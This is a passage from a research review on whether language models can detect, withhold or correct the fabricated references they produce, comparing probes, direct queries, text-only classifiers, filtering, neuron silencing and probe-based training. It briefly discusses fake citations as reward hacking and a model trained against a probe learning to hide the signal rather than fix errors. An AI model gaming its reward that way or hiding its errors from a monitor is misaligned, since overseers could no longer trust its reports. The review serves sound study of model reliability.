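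Roy and colleagues' probes were weaker than those of Obeso and colleagues, whose linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.95 on trivia. Roy and colleagues trained each probe on at most 400 questions and used activations only from the end of the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer. Obeso and colleagues had about 25,000 labelled answers and could pick out the most suspicious token anywhere in an entity.

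The kind of text also matters, and the two studies agree on this more than their conclusions suggest. For Llama 3.1 8B, Obeso and colleagues found that entropy slightly outperformed the linear probe on trivia (AUC 0.94 against 0.92), but the probe did better on LongFact (0.85 against 0.74). A trivia question usually has one right answer, so high entropy is a sign that the model lacks it. In a long answer, entropy can also be high because many true continuations are possible. A request for references on a topic likewise has many possible correct answers, which favours probes, while a question about who wrote a given title is more like trivia.

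A probe can also work before the model has written anything, when there are no output probabilities to read. In two of the seven models Roy and colleagues tested, the signal was significantly stronger at that point than a few tokens into the answer, but the AUCs there were only 0.66 and 0.63. For references, this early signal could at best indicate that a request is risky, since there is no title yet to judge.

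*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from Roy and colleagues on questions about financial documents. Across three families of models, probes had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.79. The best score from token probabilities ranged from 0.59 to 0.71, and asking the model for the probability that its answer was true gave 0.66 to 0.73. The probes' advantage was clearest among answers the models were confident about, where the signals from the output fell towards chance. On one dataset, the probes' AUC for these answers was 0.13 to 0.15 higher than that of the best output signal. If this holds for references, probes would be most useful for cases like the textbook credited to Hillier and Lieberman, where entropy and repeated questioning both fail.

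Neither study tested anything like a reference. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) used a task closer to producing a DOI in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They gave two models the name and description of a cyberattack technique or software weakness and asked for its catalogue number. They counted an answer as wrong if it contained a number that is not in the catalogue, but accepted a real number for the wrong entry. The same rule applied to references would accept a DOI that leads to a real but different paper.

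Probes alone did very well, with AUCs of 0.94 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.91 for Llama 3.1 8B. But a classifier that used the prompt, the answer's text, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers, without the activations, reached 0.99 and 0.97. Adding the activations raised its AUC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. On a second task, multiple-choice questions, activations raised the AUC by more, 0.029 and 0.060.

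The gain on catalogue numbers was small partly because there was little room for improvement. For Qwen, a classifier given only the numbers in the answer already had an AUC of 0.98. The same numbers could appear in both the training and the test data, so this classifier may have learned which ones exist. A classifier could not do that for DOIs in general, because there are far too many and a fabricated one may never have appeared before. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data how well any of the methods would work on numbers absent from training.

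Li and colleagues also rewrote each number as a separate statement that it exists in the catalogue, and trained the probe on the model's activations for that statement. Qwen's probe improved from 0.94 to 0.98, so the wording of a model's input can affect a probe as well as a direct query. But the better probe still added only 0.004 when combined with the other information.

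## Checking that the signal is knowledge and not plausibility

A self-check can beat chance even if the model has learned nothing about which works exist, because fabricated references may look different from real ones. If a model tends to invent papers with two authors and a recent date, a check that flags such references will catch many fabrications. It will also flag real papers that fit this pattern and miss fabrications that don't. Such a check measures plausibility, meaning how real a reference looks to someone who doesn't know the work.

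Probes are especially prone to detecting plausibility instead of knowledge, because they are trained to use any pattern that separates the labelled groups. Asking the model directly involves no such training, but the model can still answer "yes" because a title sounds right.

### How much the text alone reveals

Naser trained classifiers that use only the text of a reference, without access to a database or to the model that wrote it. He described each of 69,557 generated references by 27 features, such as the length of the title, whether it contains a colon, the number of authors, the variety of their initials, the year, the length of the journal's name and the form of the DOI. The best classifier used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. It had an AUC of 0.876, compared with 0.726 for a simple linear classifier.

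No single feature was very informative. The year alone gave an AUC of 0.619 and the length of the author list 0.601. On average, references labelled hallucinated were dated about a year later than the others and listed fewer authors (1.81 against 2.07). Only 5% of them contained "et al.", compared with 22% of the others.

Different models share much of this pattern. When Naser trained the classifier on nine models and tested it on the tenth, the AUC averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

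The AUC of 0.876 is close to those of GPT-4's direct query (0.887) and the title probe on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.888). But an AUC depends on which references are in the test and how they were labelled, so we can't conclude from these similar values that the two checks add almost no information beyond the text.

Naser's labels are very different from labels for whether a reference exists. His classifier learned to separate confirmed matches from all other references, and about 60% of those others probably refer to real works. If those works got the same scores as other real works, even a perfect test of existence would have a measured AUC of at most 1 − 0.60/2, or 0.70, by the rule that Menon and colleagues proved. Naser's classifier did much better, so it must also detect how accurately a model reproduced a real paper. Errors in the authors or year lower the match score used to assign the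 labels, which may be why the authors and year are such useful features.

The classifier may also recognise particular papers. Several models cite the same famous works, and Naser does not describe any step to keep a work from appearing in both the training and the test data. A work's title length, author list and year together nearly identify it. References from Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the hardest to classify, and these models cited the least famous papers, which fits this explanation. But references from GPT-5-nano were nearly as hard to classify, even though it cited the most famous papers.

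A fair comparison would run a text-only classifier and a self-check on the same references with the same labels. It would then test whether adding the self-check's score to the text features raises the AUC.

Kim and colleagues did test whether their HALLMARK benchmark contains such shortcuts. A linear classifier with eight features, including title length, year and the presence of a DOI, was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for always guessing "hallucinated". This small gain is reassuring, but a stronger classifier might do better on HALLMARK, since Naser's linear classifier was far weaker than his best one.

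Part of the benchmark has clearer shortcuts. In four of its error types, the reference cites a real work but gets a detail wrong, such as the conference. On these, a classifier that used only surface features caught 46.8% of the false references with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. Most of these false references were made by altering records, which leaves traces, while nearly all the correct ones come from real bibliographies.

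### Whether another model can read the signal

It is reasonable to expect a model to have privileged access to its own errors, meaning that its activations contain information about them that an outside reader of the text lacks. A model that is making up a name has no memory of the right one, and its activations may reflect that, while another model has only the text and its own memory to go on. A probe on the model that wrote the text should therefore have an advantage.

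A simple comparison between two models can hide this advantage, because one model may know more and the other may write text that is easier to check. Both effects cancel if each model reads both sets of text:

own-text advantage = ½ × (A on A's text + B on B's text − A on B's text − B on A's text),

where each term is an AUC. Suppose model A scores 0.92 on its own text and 0.94 on B's, and model B scores 0.90 on its own and 0.86 on A's. A does better on B's text than on its own, but there is still a small own-text advantage of 0.01.

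Obeso and colleagues made this kind of comparison with five open models. They trained an adapted probe on each model's own long answers, then used it to score the answers of the other four. The AUC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC on the model's own. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B also worked about equally well whether it was trained on Mistral's answers or on those of Llama 3.1 8B. These probes therefore mostly detect something that a model can also pick up by reading another model's answers.

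Even so, the probes may detect more than plausibility. Two models trained on much of the same text will remember many of the same facts, so one can recognise the other's errors from memory. Two other results suggest that memory matters. Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, and all the probes did better on text from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state correct facts that smaller ones don't know enough to verify. However, the larger models' probes also had more trainable parameters, which could partly explain why they did better.

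In October 2026, Gupta and Buscaldi reported in *External Observers May See More Clearly* that another model's activations can be better for detecting hallucinations than those of the model that wrote the text. Mistral 7B had answered questions from supplied passages, and they trained classifiers to find the token at which a hallucination begins in its answers. Some classifiers used Mistral's own activations, and others used those of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, as it processed the same answers.

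They scored the classifiers by the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flags that are correct) against detection rate. Random guessing would score about 0.005 because so few tokens begin a hallucination.

| Classifier | Mistral reading itself | SmolLM2 reading Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with rules on label order | 0.172 | 0.227 |
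| The same with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with rules on label order | 0.043 | 0.079 |

SmolLM2 did better with three of the five classifiers and worse with two. The differences are small and rest on one pair of models, one random seed and 57 hallucinations. Gupta and Buscaldi did not have Mistral read SmolLM2's answers, so their results can't be used to calculate an own-text advantage. The task also required comparing an answer with a passage, which a small model can do without much stored knowledge.

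Both studies count against a large private signal in the activations, but neither tested references separately. The best evidence for a private signal is still Kadavath and colleagues' finding that two models each predicted their own successes somewhat better than the other's. A good outside reader for references would be a model that has never seen the cited works. If a probe on that model did as well as a probe on the model that wrote the references, plausibility would be enough to explain the result.

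### Where in the model the signal appears

The year probe that Chen and colleagues trained on Qwen worked best at layer 2, probably because it relies on the year itself. Their probes for the other four fields also did fairly well at layers 2 to 4. All five did worse at layers 6 to 10. After that, the author and title probes recovered, the DOI and venue probes changed little, and the year probe declined.

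Much of the signal in these other fields may also come from the tokens themselves, though Chen and colleagues did not test this. A probe could do well in the early layers by learning that certain surnames and venues are more common in correct references. A model would presumably need more layers to connect a whole title with the names that belong to it. If so, the later rise in the author and title probes' performance is more likely to reflect memory, but for authors that rise is only about 0.04.

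Probes that succeed in early layers could still be detecting knowledge, though, since a memorized sequence of names might leave a trace within a few layers. Qwen's probes also failed to transfer between fields, which would be surprising if they all detected a general impression that something looks wrong. But each field could have its own giveaways, such as recent years or common surnames.

Training the same probe on the token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that enter the first layer, would show how much of the signal comes from token identity. Keeping each paper entirely in either the training data or the test data would also help. Chen and colleagues separated the data by topic, but a famous paper can appear under more than one topic. *Attention Is All You Need*, for example, would fit their topics on machine translation, efficient attention and vision transformers.

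### References that look right but are wrong

Another approach is to choose false references that look as convincing as real ones. In HALLMARK's swapped author lists, for example, the title and authors are real but don't belong together. The median model caught about half of these and two-thirds of the titles altered by a word or two, but at least 81% of every other main type of false reference.

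The table uses Kim and colleagues' results. It gives both rates because some models flag so many references of every kind that they catch swapped lists by accident.

| Model | Swapped author lists flagged | Correct references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72% | 70% |
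| Qwen3-235B | 52% | 53% |

The last three models flag references with swapped author lists hardly more often than correct ones, or slightly less often, so their verdicts show almost no memory of who wrote these papers. The two Claude models clearly have some knowledge of this. They might catch some swaps without remembering the paper, by noticing that the listed authors usually work on something else, but that still requires knowing about the authors. Catching a swapped list doesn't show that a model can recognise a work that does not exist.

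The 27 real papers that Kim and colleagues had first labelled false happen to test the reverse case, in which a real work looks invented. A language model had generated 23 of these references when asked to make some up. Opus 4.7 flagged 8 of the 27 as fabricated, GPT-5.1 flagged 14 and Sonnet 4.6 flagged 19. Sonnet therefore flagged 70% of these papers, compared with 16% of correct references overall. This suggests that it often rejects references because they look invented or because the work is obscure, but 27 papers are too few to tell which.

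### Papers published after the training cutoff

Papers published after a model's training cutoff can be used to test whether a check for fabricated references relies on memory, because they look much like older papers but the model cannot remember them. A check that relies on memory should do worse on the newer papers, while one that relies only on how references look should treat old and new papers alike.

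Kim and colleagues collected 300 real machine-learning papers from 2024 and 2025 and added 148 false references. The table shows how many real papers each model wrongly flagged. The Claude figures for both periods come from May 2026, because those models' behaviour had changed by September.

| Model | Real papers flagged, 2021–2023 | Real papers flagged, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7% | 7% |
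| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70% | 76% |

GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% on older papers to 76% on new ones, and two models that had rarely flagged older papers flagged most of the new ones. The models' verdicts evidently depend on more than how natural a title sounds.

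But each record includes the year, so a model may be reacting to the date. GPT-5.1, whose cutoff is September 2024, flagged 56% of the real papers from 2024 and 99% of those from 2025. Either failing to recall the 2025 papers or tending to reject anything dated 2025 could produce this increase. In a separate test on biomedical papers from 2026, the models gave the date as the reason for 89% of their false alarms, compared with 2% on biomedical papers from before their cutoffs. Repeating the machine-learning test without the year would show how much of the increase comes from the date.

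A later training cutoff helps. GPT-5.4, whose training data runs to August 2025, wrongly flagged 28% of the real papers from 2024 and 57% of those from 2025. Its training data should cover 2024, so a model can fail to recognise a paper that is old enough to be in its training data.

Kim and colleagues also told four models that their training data has a cutoff and asked them to answer "uncertain" if they could not recall a paper. Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" for 49% of the references in the recent set and 9% of those in the older set. GPT-5.1 did so for 94% of the recent references and 53% of the older ones, and Qwen3-235B did so for nearly all references in both sets. Sonnet can therefore partly separate unfamiliar works from false ones, unless its answers were based only on the publication dates.

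### Could the models name the authors?

The two Claude models have the latest cutoffs in the study, probably in August and October 2025. They may have held steady because they remember the recent papers, or because they accept unfamiliar papers that look normal. To separate these explanations, Kim and colleagues gave three models the usual direct query about 150 of the real papers from 2024 and 2025. They also gave the models only each paper's title and year and asked for its authors and venue. They counted a paper as recalled if at least half of the distinct surnames across the model's list and the true list appeared in both.

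| Model | Papers recalled | Recalled papers accepted | Other papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 91% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 87% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | none to accept | 8% |

Sonnet's verdicts depended heavily on whether it could name a paper's authors, although it recalled only about 15 papers. GPT-5.1 recalled none and flagged 92% of the papers. Opus accepted most papers whether or not it could name their authors, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence that Opus is well calibrated and not just repeating what it has memorized.

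The result is ambiguous about what Opus knows. Recognising a paper's title is easier than listing its authors, so Opus may remember that a paper exists without being able to say who wrote it. It may also accept anything that looks normal, in which case the signal would reflect plausibility rather than knowledge.

The false references from the same period give some evidence that Opus relies on recognition and not just plausibility. Opus flagged 72% of the 148 false references, of which 58 had obvious faults such as a future date or placeholder authors. Even if it caught all 58, it must also have caught about half of the other 90, and it flagged only 7% of the real papers. Most of those 90 are altered records, however, so a better test would ask Opus both questions about completely invented references from the same years.

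### Whether a detector works on new data

A probe that has learned a peculiarity of one dataset should fail on another. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found such a peculiarity in RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied material. Hallucinations were far more common in one of its three tasks, turning structured data into prose. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of those answers contained a hallucination, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries.

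Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that labels every answer to the structured-data task hallucinated and every other answer correct. Its AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.73 for ReDeEP, a leading detector that reads a model's internal computations, and 0.70 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. When the tasks were scored separately, ReDeEP's AUC was only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58. A linear probe could identify the structured-data task perfectly from the model's activations, so a detector trained on them could easily learn to recognize the task instead of the hallucinations.

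A check could also separate real references from fabricated ones using only their topic. Suppose 90% of a model's references are real on one topic and 10% on another, with equal numbers from each. The check scores every reference on the first topic high and every reference on the second low. If we pair a random real reference with a random fabricated one, the real one comes from the first topic and the fabricated one from the second in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. In another 18%, both come from the same topic and tie, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, although the check uses no information about any individual work.

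Chen and colleagues split their data by topic, but a probe could still learn that, for example, references on machine-learning topics are less likely to be fabricated than those on operating-systems topics, and apply this to new topics. Comparing real and fabricated references only within the same topic would rule this out.

When Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on the question-answering dataset SQuAD, the AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.55, which is close to chance. They also cite earlier work in which adding negations to the test sentences reduced the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier to chance.

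In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets and found another kind of flaw: four of the datasets put the correct and the hallucinated answer in the prompt. A score based only on the similarity of the answers' wording reached an AUC of 0.98 on one of these four, so a high AUC there is no evidence that a method detects the model's uncertainty. This similarity score was at chance on the two datasets without the flaw. On one of those, RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. On the other, HaluBench, two supervised probes reached 0.91, while the methods that need no labels stayed near chance.

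The HaluBench result shows that probes can work without the answer in the prompt, but they may still use other shortcuts. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained and tested their probes on parts of the same dataset, which covers several domains. Their text score compares one answer with another and does not learn from labels, so it could miss cues that a trained text classifier would find.

The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained did much better on new data. Their linear probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.87 on both LongFact and long medical answers, which were not in its training data, and 0.86 on mathematics problems. On long answers, probes trained on short trivia answers had AUCs about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

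The task may explain the difference. RAGTruth tests whether an answer agrees with a supplied document, while Obeso and colleagues' long answers came mostly from the model's memory, as references do. The failures on RAGTruth are therefore weak evidence that probes for fabricated references would fail. But Obeso and colleagues used the same kind of web search to label both their training data and their long medical answers. If the search tends to miss obscure facts, a probe that detects obscurity will do well on both sets of data.

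### The controls a convincing study needs

The most informative study would use a model whose training text is public, so that researchers can search it for each work. They could compare three groups of references: real works that appear in the training text, real works that do not, and works the model fabricated. The groups should match in topic, year, number of authors and, for the real works, number of citations. Researchers should check the labels by hand, especially for obscure works.

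If the signal is memory, it should separate real works in the training data from fabricated ones, but it should not separate other real works from fabricated ones, because the model has no more information about them than about fabrications. If the signal is plausibility, it should separate both kinds of real work from fabricated ones. An AUC of 0.90 for works in the training data and 0.52 for other real works would be strong evidence of memory. If the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.85, most of the apparent knowledge would be plausibility.

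The researchers should train a text-only classifier on the same references and report how much the self-check adds to it. If they use a probe, they should also compare it with a probe on the token embeddings and a probe on another model reading the same references, then repeat the comparison with the two models' roles swapped. They should test the classifier and the probes on works, topics and disciplines absent from the training data. For direct queries, they should repeat the test without the year and ask separately for the authors. They should report results separately for altered titles and swapped author lists, along with the false-alarm rate on the unaltered records.

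## Using the signal to withhold or correct references

If a model's answers or activations separate real references from fabricated ones, a program can use that signal to show the user fewer fabrications. The simplest way is to delete doubtful references from a finished list, which requires only the model's text. With access to the model's internals, a program can stop the model partway through a doubtful answer or alter the activations that lead to an error. Developers can also train the model on the signal.

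### Filtering a finished list

A filter scores each reference and deletes those below a cut-off. Agrawal and colleagues judge filters by the share of references kept and the share of kept references that are fabricated (the false discovery rate). Plotting one against the other for every cut-off gives a curve, which a user can use to find the cut-off that keeps the most references with a tolerable share of fabrications.

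Suppose a model lists 20 references, 12 real and 8 fabricated. Without a filter, 40% of the list is fabricated. A cut-off of 0.5 on the signal might keep 9 real references and 2 fabricated ones. That is 55% of the original list, and 18% of the references kept are fabricated. A stricter cut-off might keep only 5 references, all real. Deleting references at random would leave the fabricated share at about 40%, while a perfect check could keep all 12 real references, or 60% of the list, and remove every fabricated one.

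For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, filtering by indirect queries left far fewer fabrications than filtering by direct queries when both kept the same number of references. For GPT-4, the two methods did about equally well. Combining them gave the best trade-off between removing fabrications and keeping references for every model.

Agrawal and colleagues list indirect scores for 60 titles per model, which allow a rough estimate of the benefit of deleting every title that scored 0. At GPT-4's overall fabrication rate, this would keep 56% of a list and cut the fabricated share from 47% to 11%. For ChatGPT, it would keep 44% and cut that share from 60% to 32%. The GPT-4 figure is probably optimistic, because the indirect query did better on this sample than on all 1,000 titles.

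The curves do not show which real references the filter deletes. They are likely to be the obscure ones, which a reader is least likely to find another way. A user could ask for a longer list to make up for the losses, but longer lists are less accurate. In Chen and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 45.8% of titles right when asked for five references at a time and 40.2% when asked for 15.

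Filtering was also expensive. Agrawal and colleagues spent about $412, including $75 on 3,000 Bing searches and the rest on text from the three OpenAI models. Running every check on GPT-4 cost about 7 cents per title, while the search used to label the title cost 2.5 cents. The indirect query alone used about a quarter of the tokens, so it would have cost roughly as much as the search. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that consulting publication indexes would be more accurate.

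### Stopping the model while it writes

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters would withhold doubtful references if the prompt allowed it. The test used 900 questions, a third of which had no correct citation. Explicit permission to abstain left the abstention rate near zero. Some newer models do decline. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests.

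Obeso and colleagues had a program, rather than the model, decide when to withhold an answer. Their adapted probe scored each token as the model wrote it. If any token scored above a cut-off, the program stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know". They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, not on references.

Without monitoring, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76% of the questions and got 28% of those right. With a cut-off of 0.5, it attempted 19% and got 50% of those right. The table gives the results for all five models as answers per 1,000 questions.

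| Model | Correct, unmonitored | Correct, monitored | Wrong, unmonitored | Wrong, monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

For Llama 3.3 70B, monitoring removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too great for practical use. But the monitor removed about four wrong answers for each correct one, so the loss may be acceptable where a wrong answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. Half of Llama's remaining answers are wrong, as are almost nine in ten of Qwen2.5-7B's.

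Halting may work less well for references than for short answers. Models often invent co-authors for real papers, and most citation styles put the authors before the title. A program that halted at any doubtful token would often stop at an invented name and discard a real paper before the model had written its title.

### Silencing neurons

Chen and colleagues tried to prevent errors by changing the activations of individual neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A neuron in this sense computes a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to its layer's output. The model has 27,648 such neurons in each of its 64 layers, or about 1.77 million in total. Chen and colleagues measured how much each one contributes:

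contribution = |activation| × size of the neuron's fixed list ÷ size of the layer's output,

where the size of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They averaged this over the tokens of one field, such as the title.

They then trained a classifier that uses all 1.77 million contributions to predict whether the field was wrong. A penalty during training pushed most of the classifier's weights to exactly zero, leaving only a few neurons. Because a different sample of references might select different neurons, they repeated this on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons selected in more than 60% of the runs. Of these, they kept only the neurons that contribute more when the field is wrong, which left 224 for titles, 78 for authors, 129 for years, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When they shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure, no neuron passed.

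Finally, they multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by a fixed factor while the model wrote new references. A factor of 0 silences a neuron, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 4 quadruples its activation. As a control, they silenced equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows how often each field was correct when they altered that field's neurons.

| Field | Unaltered model | Selected neurons silenced | Selected neurons amplified fourfold | Random neurons silenced |
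|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Silencing the selected neurons improved titles and authors by more than six percentage points each, but made years and venues worse. Each intervention was tested on at most 100 references (ten topics, two citation styles and five references per request), so each gain amounts to about six references.

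Chen and colleagues' significance tests treat the five fields as five observations. Amplification worsened results in all five, which gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest this test can produce with five observations. Silencing the selected neurons did better than silencing random ones in four fields and practically tied in the fifth, which gives a p-value of 0.062, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

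But random silencing worsened results in all five fields, so doing better than random silencing does not mean that the method improves the model. Compared with the unaltered model, silencing the selected neurons improved results in three fields and worsened them in two. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.31 for this comparison, so the improvement could easily be chance.

Title accuracy fell too far under amplification for chance to explain it, but the drop may reflect general damage to the model. Amplifying the title neurons also cut author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, and Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison. Contrary to expectation, amplifying the DOI neurons fourfold raised author accuracy to 23.7%, exactly as much as silencing the author neurons did.

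The model wrote a new list under each condition, so accuracy may have risen because silencing led it to cite better-known works, rather than because it corrected its errors.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, used nearly the same measure of contribution on medical exam and research questions. In four open models, neurons selected from a single layer detected wrong answers with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.86. Random sets of 500 neurons from that layer did almost as well, which suggests the information is spread widely. Altering the selected neurons changed the models' output only slightly more than altering random ones, and this advantage was not statistically significant in any of the 16 comparisons, one for each model on each dataset.

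Some of these comparisons included fewer than 50 wrong answers, so they could have missed a real effect. Vankadaru and colleagues also altered only one layer at a time, while the neurons Chen and colleagues identified are spread through the whole model. Vankadaru and colleagues' result therefore doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, but it is a reason to run a larger test on references before relying on selected neurons.

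### Why detecting an error does not correct it

Roy and colleagues tested whether the direction a probe finds in a model's activations can be used to correct wrong answers. For each of seven models, they took the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers to trivia questions. They then added multiples of this difference, three positive and three negative, to the model's activations at one layer just before it began to answer. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and multiple.

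Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that a change at one layer and one position may be too narrow to work. A result of exactly zero is still surprising, because they report it even when models drew their answers at random, and a second random attempt should sometimes be right by luck. The steering may therefore have damaged the answers, or the procedure may have been faulty.

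Even a signal that does affect errors may not be enough to correct them. A probe's score only estimates how likely an error is, but to correct an author list, the model must have stored the right names. If a model has nearly memorized the title of the enterprise modelling book, steering it away from "Approach" might well produce "Method". If it never stored a paper's co-authors, steering it away from one wrong name will probably lead to another. A fabricated title has no correct author list, so the model can only leave the reference out or replace it with a different work.

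In one experiment, Gemma 3 12B was much better at withdrawing its errors than at correcting them. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, collected 1.14 million wrong claims from Gemma's long answers. They presented each one to Gemma as a student's claim that a grader had flagged, and let Gemma maintain, correct or retract it. Gemma maintained 39% of the claims, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Only 14.7% of the attempted corrections fixed the error, while 69.4% of the retractions properly identified and withdrew it.

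### Training on internal signals

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire then used probes to train Gemma to correct or retract doubtful claims. One probe picks out checkable details in Gemma's long answers, such as names, dates and citations, and a second estimates whether each is wrong. Gemma writes several responses to each doubtful detail, and two further probes score whether a correction or retraction has succeeded. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Computing these scores for 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the responses by web search would have cost about $344,000.

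Training a model against a probe could teach it to hide the signal instead of fixing the errors. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the new text, so changes in the trained model's own activations could not raise its score.

The full system reduced wrong claims by 58%, but training alone accounts for only 10 percentage points of this. The original Gemma averaged 17.5 wrong claims per answer, out of about 64, and the trained version averaged 15.8 with no probes running. The total number of claims hardly changed, so Gemma did not improve simply by making fewer claims.

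Most of the remaining reduction came from inserting Gemma's corrections and retractions into the answer while Gemma was still writing it. This lowered the number of wrong claims to 9.6, apparently because Gemma wrote more cautiously after text that admitted an error. Gemma also fixed or retracted about 3.1 of these but changed 0.9 correct claims that the probes had wrongly flagged, which leaves the equivalent of 7.4 wrong claims. Adding the probes and insertions to untrained Gemma gave a reduction of about 31%, so more than half of the benefit did not require training.

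Training made Gemma much better at responding to flagged claims. The table gives averages over three runs without insertion. In the "best of 32" rows, Gemma wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim and the probes chose one.

| Gemma 3 12B | Flagged errors fixed | Flagged errors retracted | Wrongly flagged claims left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one response | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| Before training, best of 32 | 11% | 19% | 3% |
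| After training, one response | 17% | 36% | 0% |
| After training, best of 32 | 23% | 32% | 0% |

Before training, Prasad and colleagues also had Gemma rate 256 of its own responses in words and used the ratings to choose among them. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than the choices based on these ratings, so the activations contained information about which responses were good that the ratings did not.

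The last column of the table shows a serious side effect of the training. Gemma changed or withdrew every flagged claim, including correct ones, because the reward gave it nothing for maintaining a claim. About 15% of the flags were wrong when the program inserted corrections. If the probes flagged a real but obscure paper, the trained model would withdraw or alter a correct reference.

The reported reductions don't show whether references improved, because they combine the quarter of test prompts that asked for citations with biographical, medical and legal prompts. Gemini also labelled both the training data and the test answers, so part of the improvement may come from Gemma learning to match Gemini's labelling mistakes.

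Obeso and colleagues noticed a side effect of their adapted probes that gives a more direct hint about references. They had trained the adapters to help a probe detect hallucinations, not to change what the model writes. Asked about collagen for knee arthritis, the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B listed three studies with full journal details. The adapted model also described studies in its answer, but in the reference list it wrote, "I couldn't verify the exact study I mentioned earlier". It did not remove the findings it had attributed to those studies.

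Obeso and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. They saw such changes only in adapters trained with a light penalty for altering the model's output, and only when the probe read the model's last layer. In a separate test with an equally light penalty, GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's only 34% of the time. Testing whether such training helps with references would require counting how often the adapted model expresses doubt about fabricated studies and about real ones.

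## Whether fabrication is a failure to report what the model knows

Agrawal and colleagues suggested in 2023 that if models can identify their own fabricated references, the root of the problem "may not lie in training or representation" but in generation, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. This is more cautious than concluding that a model knew all along that a reference was fabricated and failed to say so.

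A different procedure can help, since filtering a model's references using its own answers about them removes fabrications without retraining. But training may still be at fault, since it determines how likely a model is to write a given title or to write that it can't recall one. Filtering also can't supply information that the model lacks.

The conclusion that the model knew and did not say needs further assumptions. Written out in full, the argument is:

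1. The model's answers or activations separate its fabricated references from real ones better than chance.
2. They do so because of what the model remembers about the works, and not because of how the references look.
3. The model had this information when it wrote the reference.
4. The model could have used the information to omit the reference or express doubt about it.
5. The model had an opportunity to express doubt, but presented the reference as real.

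Therefore, the model knew that the reference was fabricated and did not report it.

### Not remembering a work

The first premise holds for the stronger models, at least on well-known literature. The second holds only in part, because text-only classifiers and probes on other models can detect much of the same signal. Even a signal based purely on memory may not amount to knowing that a work does not exist.

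Suppose a model recognises 80% of the real works it cites and none of the ones it invents, and a check scores recognised works 1 and all others 0. The AUC is 0.80 + 0.20/2 = 0.90, slightly higher than GPT-4's. But nothing in the model distinguishes the other 20% of real works from the fabrications. If it cites 100 real works and 100 fabricated ones, it fails to recognise 120 works, 20 of them real. For each of the 120, it could accurately report only that it can't recall the work.

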